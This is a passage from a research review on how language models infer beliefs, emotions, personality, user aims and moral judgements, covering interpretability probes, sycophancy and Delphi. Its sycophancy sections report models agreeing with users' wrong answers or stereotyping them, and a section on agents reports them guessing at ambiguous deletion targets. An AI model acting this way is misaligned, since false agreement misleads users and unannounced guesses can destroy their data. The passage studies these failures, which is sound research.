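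Beer is the wrong answer to both questions, but the account predicts it because the copied activity at that stage should mean "first drink", which is beer in the first story and tea in the second. An intervention that produces a specific error that would otherwise be strange is much better evidence than one that only raises or lowers a score.

When asked what Carla believes the *bottle* contains, the model should answer "unknown" unless the story states that she can observe Bob. Prakash and colleagues found that the model also marks the sentence about who can see whom and looks back to it later. Replacing the activity for "cannot observe" with the activity for "can observe" changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink. In layers 24 to 31, this worked only if the researchers replaced the activity at both the sentence and the question, because the markers in the two places have to match.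 The researchers are less sure what information this lookback retrieves, but think it is probably the marker for the character being watched.

Characters in these restaurant stories may not know something, but they never have false beliefs. Carla's belief about what is in her cup matches what is in it, so the model could be using the four steps just to remember who filled what. Only the lookback to the sentence about seeing is specifically about knowledge, and the story states who can see whom, so the model did not have to infer this as GPT-4 did with the transparent containers. The researchers also used only stories that the model answered correctly, so the experiment explains its successes better than its mistakes. However, they also found the mechanism in stories from the collection that includes Noor's, where some characters have false beliefs.

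### Disabling the units that respond to minds

Understanding an indirect request or an ironic remark seems to require reasoning about what the speaker thinks and wants. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) studied whether models handle these tasks, which linguists call pragmatic, with the same internal mechanisms they use for theory-of-mind tests.

They first compared the scores of 48 models. Models that did better on theory of mind also tended to do better on pragmatics (a correlation of 0.68), and theory-of-mind scores predicted pragmatic scores better than tests of grammar and sentence meaning did. But stronger models tend to be better at most things, so the researchers also disabled parts of 20 models.

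The method comes from brain imaging, where researchers look for regions that are more active when people read about minds than when they read matched stories about something else. In one story, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl and Mia moves them while he is out. The matching story is about printed bus timetables that are out of date. Both stories involve something that misrepresents the facts, but only in the first is it a person's belief. Other stories were about communicative intentions, economic games and moral responsibility. GPT-5 wrote 1,400 of these items, based on ones that had worked in studies of people.

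The researchers recorded each unit's activity just before the model answered. They used a statistical test to find units that responded differently to the two kinds of story, and set the most responsive ones, at most 1% of the total, to zero. For comparison, they disabled the same number of the least responsive units. Averaged over all the models and sets of stories, accuracy fell as follows:

| Tests | Estimated fall | 95% interval |
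|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind | 0.25 | 0.14 to 0.35 |
| … beyond the fall from disabling the comparison units | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Pragmatics | 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.39 |
| … beyond the fall from disabling the comparison units | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.12 |
| Grammar and sentence meaning | 0.13 | −0.10 to 0.35 |

These are estimates from a regression, not percentage points. If they are all on the same scale, about three-quarters of the damage to theory of mind and pragmatics would also have occurred with the comparison units. The remainder is small but, judging by the intervals, probably real. The fall in pragmatics was not reliably larger than the fall in grammar and sentence meaning, which is one reason the researchers call their evidence suggestive.

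The results for intentions were weaker than those for beliefs. Only the units the researchers found with the false-belief and economic-game stories did reliably more damage than the comparison units. The units they found with the stories about communicative intentions did not, although those units should have mattered most for pragmatics. Tsvilodub and colleagues describe this as puzzling.

Disabling the units also made the models worse, to a similar degree, at tracking objects and their changing states. This fits the restaurant experiment, where reporting Carla's belief depended largely on remembering which person went with which container. Some mechanisms that seem specific to understanding minds may be general ones for following a story.

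### Emotions of characters and users

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, represents emotions in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over the stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions. They also removed patterns common in emotionally neutral text. This gave them a direction in the model's activity for each emotion, called an "emotion vector".

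These vectors also responded to messages from users. The vector for "desperate" was activated by a message from someone who had been out of work for 18 months and had just received an eviction notice. In another test, a user reported taking Tylenol for back pain, and the researchers changed only the number of milligrams, from a safe dose to a dangerous one. The activity along the emotion vectors changed with the number, so the model must have used some knowledge about doses.

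The researchers measured these responses just before the model began its reply, so a vector might reflect the user's feelings, the tone of the coming reply or both. The "loving" vector was active for all twelve messages about emotional situations, probably more because the replies were sympathetic than because of what the users felt. The vectors represent whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, rather than tracking one person's feelings throughout. But according to *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), which summarises the study, the model also has separate representations for the emotions of the present speaker and of the other speaker. It could use these to distinguish a user's anger from the calm tone of its own reply.

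In the main intervention, the researchers asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and converted its choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Activating the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and activating "hostile" lowered it by 303. For comparison, formatting data into tables scored 1,374 and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. The vectors clearly affect what the model does, but the experiment tested the model's own stated preferences, so it is only indirect evidence that the model uses the vectors to infer how someone else feels.

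*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that human emotions have variable patterns of brain activity, whereas Claude's representations of emotions are consistent. It adds that these representations influence Claude's output but don't reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation the way human emotions do. Both points are reasons to doubt that Claude has emotions, but they don't count against its representing other people's emotions, since a consistent representation of anger would be useful for recognising it in many different people.

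### How much word associations can explain

A story that is forbidden to use the word "desperate" can still contain other words associated with desperation. In one such story, a man has lost his job and his wife and is facing arrest. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested how much can be inferred from such vocabulary alone. He used fastText and two similar methods, which give each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words it tends to appear near. He then averaged these lists over all the words in a story, which discards word order and doesn't involve a language model.

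The averages matched stories to the right one of twelve emotions 41% to 51% of the time, depending on the method, compared with 8% for guessing. Anthropic had not released its stories, so Barenholtz used some that another model had written from the same instructions. The result therefore can't be compared directly with Claude's, but it shows that a probe can identify emotions in new stories that cover new topics and contain no emotion words, by detecting associated vocabulary.

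The objection also applies to the maps that probes found in Llama 2. Averaged word lists accounted for 50% to 59% of the variation in where places are, compared with about 87% for Llama 2 7B. Most of the model's advantage came from putting places in the right country. It was much worse at arranging places within a country, which a map should do.

Barenholtz does not claim that models have no representations beyond word associations. He points out that his method can't explain the effects of interventions and can't be used on tests like the Tylenol one, where the wording hardly changes. He did not rerun the belief probes, but the arithmetic of Noor's story also applies to averaged words. An average adds up each word's contribution, so a linear probe on it could get at most three of the four rows right. The evidence on beliefs is therefore less open to this objection than the evidence on emotions.

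A direction can also look more specific than it is because of how researchers construct it. In a study of 25 models that Barenholtz discusses, Tagliabue and colleagues found a direction for pain that seemed almost unrelated to fear. They had subtracted the average of some comparison sentences, several of which were about fear, and this removed much of what pain and fear had in common. When they compared both with neutral sentences instead, the similarity between the two directions rose from 0.12 to 0.58, where 1 would mean identical directions. The emotion vectors in Claude could have a related problem, because Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted the average of all the emotions.

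### From a direction to a belief

The sentence "Ana believes that the shop is shut" identifies a person, an attitude and a proposition. A vector for anger indicates only that anger is relevant, not who is angry or what they are angry about.

The directions that Zhu and colleagues found are closer to a belief, but the researchers added the proposition themselves after the story. The model's activity then indicated whether the main character would accept it. This doesn't show that the model had already represented Noor's belief while reading about her. The probes do seem to separate belief from desire, at least in this story. When Noor sees the swap, she still wants oat milk for her customer but believes that the pitcher contains almond milk.

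The lookback mechanism has more of the right structure, since it connects a character, an object and the object's contents. But "contains coffee" is a very simple belief. A harder test would be a story in which Ana doesn't know that Rossi's and the Yellow Door are the same shop. If the model gave both names the same marker, it couldn't represent her belief that one is shut and the other open. A story about what Bob thinks Carla believes would test whether the mechanism can represent a belief about another belief. None of these experiments included either kind of story.

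### Turning internal activity into text

A probe can detect only what researchers have trained it to detect. A sentence describing the model's activity could in principle include a person, their attitude and the proposition it concerns, without anyone guessing them beforehand. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must have preserved a good deal of information about the activity.

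The description might still mislead a human reader. The two models train together, so they could come to use a word in a way that helps reconstruction but differs from its ordinary meaning. The describing model might also add plausible details that were not in the activity, as long as they did little harm to the reconstruction.

Another kind of tool, called a lens, lists individual words that correspond to a model's activity partway through its calculations. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report preliminary results for a version that more reliably reveals the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, partly by discarding sources of poor readings and filtering out spurious words.

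In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely and towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic already monitors models in use with tools that turn their activity into text, but Lindsey does not consider these tools dependable enough to be the main safeguard.

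A monitor can be useful even if it is often wrong, because people can investigate what it flags. Showing that a model represents Ana's belief, however, requires a description that is correct in that particular case. If a tool produced the sentence "Ana thinks the shop is shut", researchers would still have to change the model activity it describes and check that the model then predicted she would go in.

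## Inferring the views and aims of real writers and users

Noor, the barista in the story about the swapped milk, believes only what the story implies she believes. A real writer has beliefs, feelings and aims whether or not they show in the text, so researchers can check a model's inferences by asking the writer or seeing what the writer does later.

*A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement of Human Psychology* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between using a model to assess people, using it to simulate them, and assessing the model's own psychology. It concludes that models can help estimate personality traits and screen for symptoms, but can't yet replace validated tests or clinical judgement.

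### Personality

Psychologists often describe personality with five traits, known as the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In most studies, people rate themselves on a questionnaire, a model estimates the same traits from their words, and researchers correlate the two sets of scores.

In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023), Peters and Matz had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 infer the personality traits of 1,000 people from their Facebook updates. The models' scores had an average correlation of 0.29 with the users' own ratings. Marengo, Montag and Settanni found similar results for 1,214 Italian Facebook users in *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* (2025). The combined estimates of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro correlated with the users' own ratings at between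 0.18 (neuroticism) and 0.31 (openness). These figures control for sex and age, so the models weren't just guessing from those. But a correlation of 0.31 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation between people.

The correlation for openness, 0.31, is low partly because the questionnaire had only two questions per trait and people often answered the two inconsistently. The usual correction divides the correlation by the square root of the questionnaire's reliability, which was 0.42 for openness, and gives 0.31 / √0.42, or about 0.48. The two models' estimates of openness correlated at 0.79, so the models interpreted the posts in much the same way. They were often wrong about the same people, which makes agreement between models weak evidence that they are right.

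Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, used interviews with 518 people about their daily lives and stressful experiences. They compared four methods. The first was simply to ask GPT-5 mini for its estimates. The second was to train GPT-4.1 mini on 80% of the interviews, along with the speakers' questionnaire scores, and test it on the rest. The third was a simple regression on embeddings, lists of numbers that summarise each interview. The fourth was a cheaper form of training, applied to two older models. Its correlations with people's own ratings never exceeded 0.35, though it did better than the other methods on openness (0.26). These are the correlations for the first three methods:

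| | GPT-5 mini, untrained | GPT-4.1 mini, trained (second run) | Regression on the best embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Agreeableness | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Neuroticism | −0.03 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Extraversion | −0.09 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Openness | −0.03 | −0.14 | 0.06 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that models contain information about personality but need training to turn it into accurate scores. However, a trained model may simply have recognised which group a speaker belonged to and predicted that group's average score. The interviews came from five earlier studies of groups such as firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis and first-year students, and the questions differed between studies. A regression on smaller embeddings predicted conscientiousness better after training on 82 interviews (0.58) than on 414 (0.48), which might happen if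 it had learned something as simple as group membership. The researchers suggest that the regression's fixed settings may be partly responsible. Testing the models within a single group would help to settle the question.

Models not trained for the task did much better in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, by Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026). Seven models scored people's personalities from recordings of them saying whatever was on their minds or from their daily video diaries. The scores agreed with people's own ratings at least as well as ratings by friends and relatives usually did in earlier research. The University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind*, a news item about the study, suggests that AI may understand you better than your family does, but says the researchers didn't test this directly.

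Wright and colleagues also found that the models' scores predicted daily behaviour and mental health outcomes. This matters because a questionnaire measures how people see themselves. A man who wrongly thinks he is hard-working may say so in both his diary and the questionnaire, so a model could match his rating without measuring how hard he works.

Even an accurate personality score is little help in inferring a particular belief or intention. For example, knowing that Ana is conscientious doesn't reveal whether she thinks the shop is shut.

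### Emotions expressed and emotions felt

Emotions are closer to what a writer has in mind at a particular moment. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 social media users to supply their own posts, 729 in total, and mark which of 27 emotions each one expressed, or whether it was neutral. Five models and several human readers then labelled the same posts. Some of the human readers shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and others differed in at least two of these.

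| | Share of chosen emotions that the author had also marked | Share of the author's emotions found | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Readers similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Readers unlike the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The models identified more of the writers' emotions than human readers did, without making a higher proportion of wrong choices, but they still missed half of the emotions. For grief, sadness and curiosity, readers similar to the writer did as well as the models or better. Telling the models the writer's age, gender and race helped only slightly.

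Li and colleagues describe the writers' labels as reports of private states, but the instructions asked which emotions the *post* expressed. Someone who posted a cheerful holiday photo during a miserable week might reasonably have marked "joy". The study therefore tests whether readers recognise what writers meant to express, which is closer to a communicative intention than to a hidden feeling. To test whether readers can detect hidden feelings, researchers would need to ask writers how they felt when they wrote each post. Even then, readers could not detect a feeling that had no effect on the wording.

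### The person or the group

Suppose a model correctly predicts that Ana, who is 25 and lives in a city, wants more cycle lanes. It may have inferred this from what she wrote, or from what young people in cities tend to want. To tell which, researchers can compare its predictions with those of a model given only her age and where she lives.

In a well-known study, Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people and built a simulation of each person from the interview. According to *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), the simulations matched people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. For example, if someone gave the same answer to 80% of the questions the second time, a simulation with this accuracy would get 68% right. This standard is sensible because a model can't be expected to predict people's answers better than they repeat them.

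In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), simulations based on detailed personal data predicted answers to new questions with an accuracy of 0.748, compared with 0.746 for simulations based on demographic information alone and 0.629 for random answers. Nearly all of the improvement over guessing could therefore have come from knowing which groups a person belonged to. The personal data did help models predict how people's answers would differ from one another, but the correlation between predicted and actual answers averaged only 0.197. The results may differ from Park's because an interview can cover many of the same subjects as a survey, whereas this study tested predictions about less familiar questions.

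The same problem arises when models infer personal facts. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, gave models the usernames of 1,384 people who had reported their age, gender, social class and politics in a survey. The models looked up the accounts and identified these facts with moderate to high accuracy. For age, however, guessing "25 to 64" for everyone would also have done well, because that range was a single category and the median age in the survey they came from was 33. In a separate test with invented accounts, the models relied partly on names and profile pictures to infer gender and politics, so they weren't judging only from the text.

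Working out who wrote an anonymous text is a separate task, because punctuation and favourite phrases can identify the writer without revealing the writer's beliefs or aims.

### Answers that follow the user's opinion

An assistant can also pick up a user's views during a conversation and change its answers to fit them, which researchers call sycophancy. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), users stated a wrong answer as their opinion, without giving reasons. Models agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average, and one model did so 95.1% of the time.

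The models must have responded to what users wrote to agree with them so often, but this doesn't require any understanding of belief. When a user writes "I think the answer is B", the letter B may just become more likely to appear in the reply. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) raises the related possibility that any claim in a prompt can sway a model, whoever makes it. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, whether users described themselves as beginners or experts also made very little difference. A person who considered why the user held the opinion would normally take an expert's opinion more seriously.

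In the KaBLE tests, models often made the opposite error. They checked whether a user's belief was true and, when it was false, denied that the user held it. In both cases, the models confused what the user believes with what is true.

Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared the effect of a user's stated opinion with that of the user's political group. They asked 13 models to comment on 450 invented news items, each of which contained evidence for both left-wing and right-wing views. Some prompts included an opinion, some described the user's group, and some did both. Other models then rated the comments from −10 (left) to +10 (right). The table shows how much further right three of the models' comments were when the group or opinion was right-wing than when it was left-wing:

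| | User's group | User's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

Across the 13 models, those that responded more to the group tended to respond less to the opinion (a correlation of −0.76). Kimi's negative figure means it moved away from users' opinions. It must have detected those opinions to do so, but a test that measured only agreement would not have shown this.

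Sometimes the models gave more weight to a user's group than to what the user had said. When a user from a group called "Committed Conservatives" expressed a left-wing opinion, Kimi's comments moved 6.9 points to the right and GPT-OSS-120B's moved 6.8. Anyone trying to understand this user would have given more weight to the opinion. Fu and colleagues call this stereotyping, though the models didn't have to guess the group's politics, because the prompt described them. The prompt also said that the comment was for this user, which a model might take as a request to write something the user would like. The exact sizes of the shifts are uncertain because the models that rated the comments agreed less when a prompt contained both a group and an opinion.

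### What an incomplete request was for

Suppose Ana tells an AI agent to "delete the old invoices" without saying which ones count as old. The agent can ask her, state an assumption and go ahead, or guess without telling her. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts research agents' responses to vague questions in a similar way. For a research report, a stated assumption is often good enough, because the user can correct it and ask again. It helps Ana much less if the agent has already deleted invoices she wanted to keep.

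*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five set-ups of the coding agents OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex on incomplete instructions for managing computer systems. The researchers varied how clearly each instruction stated the aim and the target, and how much damage a mistake could do. Agents acted on the wrong target mainly because it was unclear which target the user meant. They responded only weakly to signs that a mistake would be more damaging, although most users would want more care in such cases, even if they hadn't said so.

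An agent may also fail for reasons unrelated to the missing information. *AM-Bench* (2026) therefore compares how the same system handles incomplete and complete versions of each request. If the agent deletes the wrong invoices even when Ana specifies the dates, the problem isn't that it misunderstood what she wanted.

Developers can train agents to ask more often. In *CLEAT* (2026), a trained agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions. An agent that always asked would score 100% on these without understanding any of them, so its decisions on complete instructions matter too. The trained agent correctly decided whether to ask on 83.95% of vague and complete instructions combined. Because this is lower than its score on vague instructions alone, it must have asked an unnecessary question on more than 16% of the complete ones.

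The wording of a test can also encourage agents to ask questions. *LHAW* (2026) prompts agents to use a tool to ask the user for "any missing details", though they still have to decide whether anything is missing. Without this prompt, an agent might ask less often.

Asking a question shows at most that an agent has noticed a gap. A better test of whether it can infer Ana's aim would include a clue elsewhere. For example, her inbox might contain a message from her accountant asking for every invoice since 2020. An agent that understood why this mattered would delete only invoices from before 2020, and would change that cutoff if the message gave a different year.

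### What ordinary use can show

In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) used a language model to draw conclusions about 18 regular ChatGPT users from their chat histories. For instance, the model might conclude from a request for help with a sick-leave email that the user feels under pressure to work while ill. Each participant rated about 12 conclusions. Participants chose half of these because they stood out, and the system chose the other half because they seemed sensitive.

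The participants rated 77.2% of the conclusions as accurate. This may overestimate how much the model had learned about them as individuals, because people tend to accept vague descriptions of themselves, even when everyone receives the same one. For example, the conclusion that a user feels under pressure to work while ill would be true of many people. Showing participants some conclusions about other users would have provided a baseline.

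The errors are more informative. In one, the model confused the user with the subject of a text, taking details from a job advertisement that a participant had pasted into the chat as facts about the participant. In another, it mistook a passing aim for a lasting trait by treating a single request as a habit. The user wanted to reply, "I only asked you one time." Researchers might not have thought to test for either mistake.

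Conversation logs alone are even harder to interpret, because they seldom record what the user wanted beforehand. If Ana doesn't complain about which invoices the agent deleted, the agent may have understood her, or she may not have noticed a mistake yet. Logs also can't show how the agent would have acted if she had wanted something else. To find that out, researchers need to vary the user's aim while keeping the request the same.

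## Predicting human moral judgements

If Ana lies to her neighbour that the shop is shut so that she can get the last loaf herself, most people will probably think she did something wrong. To test whether language models can predict such judgements, researchers give people and models the same cases and measure how closely their answers agree. Close agreement shows that a model can predict what those people would say, but not that the people are right or that the model reached its answers in the same way.

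In 2023, Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios with people's average ratings and found a correlation of 0.95. The model's ratings could therefore account for about 90% of the variation in people's average ratings across scenarios.

A correlation between a model's moral ratings and people's doesn't measure every kind of error. If a model rated every act two points more harshly than people did, the correlation would still be perfect. A high correlation is also easier to reach when the cases mix terrible acts with kind ones, because those are easy to tell apart.

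High agreement between model and human judgements has encouraged proposals to replace human participants in psychology experiments with models. In *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, Lin (2024) argues that two of the assumptions behind these proposals are fallacies. The first is that a model represents the average person, when in fact developers train models on unrepresentative text and then try to make them better than average. The second is that models and people use the same mental processes if they give the same answers.

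### Delphi

In October 2021, the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a model built to predict moral judgements. If a user typed "helping a friend spread fake news", Delphi returned "it's bad". Its developers introduced it in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) and described it again in a journal article, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025).

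Researchers trained Delphi on 1.7 million judgements, mostly from white, educated crowdworkers in the United States. They made many of these examples by combining or negating others, so the dataset contains fewer than 1.7 million separate opinions. For instance, they could turn "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", a statement that Delphi should reject.

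On new examples from the same collection, Delphi agreed with crowdworkers 92.8% of the time. GPT-4 agreed 79.5% of the time, but had been given no examples of these crowdworkers' judgements. Worked examples alone raised GPT-3's agreement from 60.2% to 82.8%. Delphi reached 86.9% after training on only 0.1% of the data, roughly 1,700 examples, so much of its ability probably came from its earlier training on ordinary text and common-sense questions.

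Delphi's answers to the public were more erratic. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, it rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as okay but spending $15 billion as wasteful. Users could also easily get racist and sexist verdicts from it, and within days the website had a disclaimer. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us* reports that Delphi labelled becoming a robot "bad" and becoming a cyborg "acceptable".

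### Prediction or verdict

Talat, Blix and colleagues made the most general criticism of Delphi in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021). They recall a contest, described by Francis Galton in 1907, in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess was very nearly right. Averaging worked because the ox's weight didn't depend on anyone's opinion and could be checked with a scale. Talat and colleagues think treating morality the same way is a category error. An average of moral opinions often reflects the majority's view, and majorities have supported slavery and still support discrimination against Roma people in parts of Europe.

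They expanded the argument in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022). They argue that a system that replies "it's wrong" is making a moral claim, even if its developers meant only to describe opinion. In their view, moral views improve through debate, but nobody can debate with Delphi or hold it responsible. They also object that its training data mixes morality with other matters. Delphi called it "bad" for someone with a soy allergy to drink soy milk, which is unwise rather than immoral.

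In their 2025 article, Jiang and colleagues take a position on most of these points, though they don't answer them one by one. They say they designed Delphi to predict judgements, not to prescribe a moral truth, that they don't necessarily endorse the judgements in their data, and that Delphi isn't ready to guide anyone's decisions. They deliberately included social conventions, citing psychologists who find no coherent line between these and moral norms. Their method follows a 1951 proposal by the philosopher John Rawls to look for patterns in many people's judgements of particular cases. Rawls later added that general principles should sometimes correct those judgements, and the researchers built versions of Delphi intended to do this.

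This is a good defence of Delphi as a research tool. A survey could check the claim "Most of our crowdworkers would call this wrong". But Delphi's reply was "it's wrong", which leaves out whose opinion it is.

The corrections also make it harder to describe Delphi as purely predictive. To look for prejudice, the researchers combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people and counted each denial that a group had a right as an error. Delphi made this error in 1.3% of cases overall and about 6% of those involving social class or wealth. Additional training, much of it on questions about social groups, reduced the overall figure to 0.7%. But if the crowdworkers shared a prejudice, a perfect predictor of their opinions would reproduce it. Counting that as an error means judging the crowdworkers' opinions by a principle, as Rawls's later method recommends.

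### Same outcome, different intention

Agreement on ordinary cases reveals little about whether a model considers what people intend, because bad intentions and bad outcomes usually go together. Psychologists separate them by varying one at a time:

| | The neighbour goes without bread | The neighbour gets bread anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Ana believes the shop is shut | accidental harm | no harm |
| Ana knows it is open and wants the last loaf | deliberate harm | attempted harm |

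Within each column, the outcome is the same and only Ana's state of mind differs. A model whose ratings depended only on outcomes would rate both cases in a column the same. In a 2007 experiment by Liane Young and colleagues, a woman puts white powder in a friend's coffee, believing it is either sugar or poison. People condemned her much more when she tried and failed to poison her friend than when she poisoned the friend by accident.

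A related test compares harm that someone uses as a means with harm that is a side effect. In *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024), Jan-Philipp Fränken and colleagues generated hundreds of such cases. In one, a policeman called Thanh could start a project to remove graffiti by covering up artistic murals. In a matching case, the loss of the murals would be a side effect. Overall, people, GPT-4 and Claude 2 all rated harm as less permissible and more intended when it was a means.

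This is evidence that the distinction affected the models' judgements. But the cases use phrases such as "as a means to" and "as a side effect of", so the models didn't have to work out what anyone intended.

Delphi's best-known examples also include the aim of the action. It judged "killing a bear" wrong, "killing a bear to save a child" okay and "killing a bear to please a child" wrong. "Save" and "please" are both pleasant words, so Delphi wasn't just adding up how pleasant the words were. However, the outcome changes too, because a child presumably survives in one case. In a broader test of 259 situations, adding context always moved Delphi's judgements in the same direction as people's. Agreement fell to 74.5% when the size of the change also had to match.

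Models may also give more or less weight than people do to the same facts. In *MoCa* (2023), Allen Nie and colleagues collected stories from 24 cognitive science papers, with labels for features such as whether a harm was avoidable. Newer models agreed better with people overall but still weighed these features quite differently from people.

Researchers could test whether inferred intentions affect a model's moral judgements by using stories that never state the intention. The story about the opera singer would be suitable, because readers have to work out that she is joking with her fellow singer but lying to the director. Researchers could ask a model how much she was to blame in each version and check whether its answer changed with the intention it had inferred.

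### What an average hides

A model can predict the average judgement perfectly and still be wrong about many people. Suppose that 90% of a population belongs to one group and 10% to another. In the larger group, 80% of people condemn a certain act, while in the smaller group only 20% do. The share of the whole population that condemns it is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

A model that predicts 74% is exactly right about the population as a whole, but it is off by 6 percentage points for the larger group and 54 for the smaller one. If it gives only the majority's verdict, it also leaves out that about a quarter of people disagree.

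*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), by Giuseppe Russo and colleagues, compared models' judgements of 1,618 real dilemmas with the range of judgements people had made about each. The models reproduced people's judgements well only when most people agreed, and did much worse as disagreement increased. They also appealed to a narrower range of values than people did. In 2024, Guilherme Almeida and colleagues repeated eight experiments on moral and legal judgement with four models. These models tended to exaggerate effects found in people, partly because their answers varied less.

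Predictions also seem to be less accurate for countries whose views are less common in the training text. Aida Ramezani and Yang Xu found in 2023 that models trained on English text predicted moral norms across many countries less well than English-speaking norms. Further training on international surveys improved the models' predictions for other countries but worsened them for English-speaking norms. Similarly, Delphi correctly treated a greeting kiss on the cheek as normal in France and rude in Vietnam, but it called eating with the left hand normal in India, where many people find it offensive.

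Combining judgements can even produce a set of opinions that makes no sense. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, a survey published in 2026, mention this problem, which Christian List and Philip Pettit analysed in 2002. For example, suppose three people agree that Ana wronged her neighbour only if she knew the shop was open and he lost out as a result:

| | Did she know? | Did he lose out? | Did she wrong him? |
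|---|---|---|---|
| First person | yes | yes | yes |
| Second person | yes | no | no |
| Third person | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each person's answers are consistent, but the majority answers to the separate questions are that Ana knew, that her neighbour lost out and that she did not wrong him. A model that correctly predicted the majority answer to every question would therefore give inconsistent answers.

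### Finding out what matters

Snoswell and colleagues reviewed 69 papers that tested the moral competence of language models. Three-quarters of the papers compared models' verdicts with a reference standard, such as crowdworkers' answers. The reviewers think matching such a standard is usually the wrong target, because reasonable people disagree about most complicated moral questions. They would prefer to test whether a model's verdicts are within reasonable limits, whether it has good reasons for them, whether it treats similar cases alike and whether its mistakes are understandable.

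Snoswell and colleagues' other main criticism is that test cases are too tidy. A typical case includes only the relevant facts, describes them with words such as "steal" or "lie", and ends by asking the reader to choose. They say this does "99% of the work" for the model. They found only one paper that required models to pick out the morally relevant details from a raw stream of information, and only three that tested whether models could recognise when they needed more information.

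Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) address part of this problem in *Discerning What Matters*. They gave six models twelve published cases and then twelve new ones with less loaded language and more irrelevant detail. In one of the new cases, Ethan visits a home to see whether it is suitable for a rescue cat. The day is warm and dogs are barking. The three children are thin, their clothes have holes, and boxes cover the floors. Ethan tells his boss what he saw, and she tells him not to tell anyone else. The story never uses the word "neglect", so a reader has to notice that the important question is now about the children.

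Some of these cases also require readers to infer feelings. In one, a woman grows tense whenever her friend's boyfriend arrives, and later confesses with her head lowered and her hands gripped together. A reader who interprets this behaviour as shame may judge her differently than one who does not.

The models and human participants listed the morally relevant features of each case, weighted them, gave reasons, reached a conclusion and said what else they would want to know. Nearly 600 people in each experiment then compared pairs of answers. The researchers estimated a score *β* for each model relative to the human answers, which can be converted into the probability that an assessor would prefer the model's answer:

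P(model preferred) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*β*))

These are the probabilities for identifying the relevant features, where 50% would mean that the model and the human did equally well:

| | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | no clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | no clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no clear difference | 45% |
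| Llama 3.3 | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Professional philosophers | not tested | no clear difference |

On the published cases, no model did significantly worse than people at any of the five tasks. On the new cases, three models did worse than people at finding the relevant features, and Claude and Gemini also did worse at weighting them. No model differed clearly from people in giving reasons or reaching a conclusion. Kilov and colleagues conclude that tidy cases make models look more competent than they are.

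The differences are small, and several features of the experiment make them hard to interpret. The researchers chose the best of several human answers for each case but used each model's first answer, so the human answers weren't typical. GPT-4o had rewritten the new cases, which may have helped it. The new cases also differed from the published ones in several ways, so the models may have done worse on them because they hadn't seen them in training rather than because of the irrelevant details.

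The assessors were members of the public, who may have been influenced by style. For the new cases, an average of 73% agreed on which answer was better, but the average majority would have been about 64% if groups of nine had chosen at random. This may help explain why the philosophers did no better than anyone else. All six models are also several generations old.

### Reconstructing a moral argument

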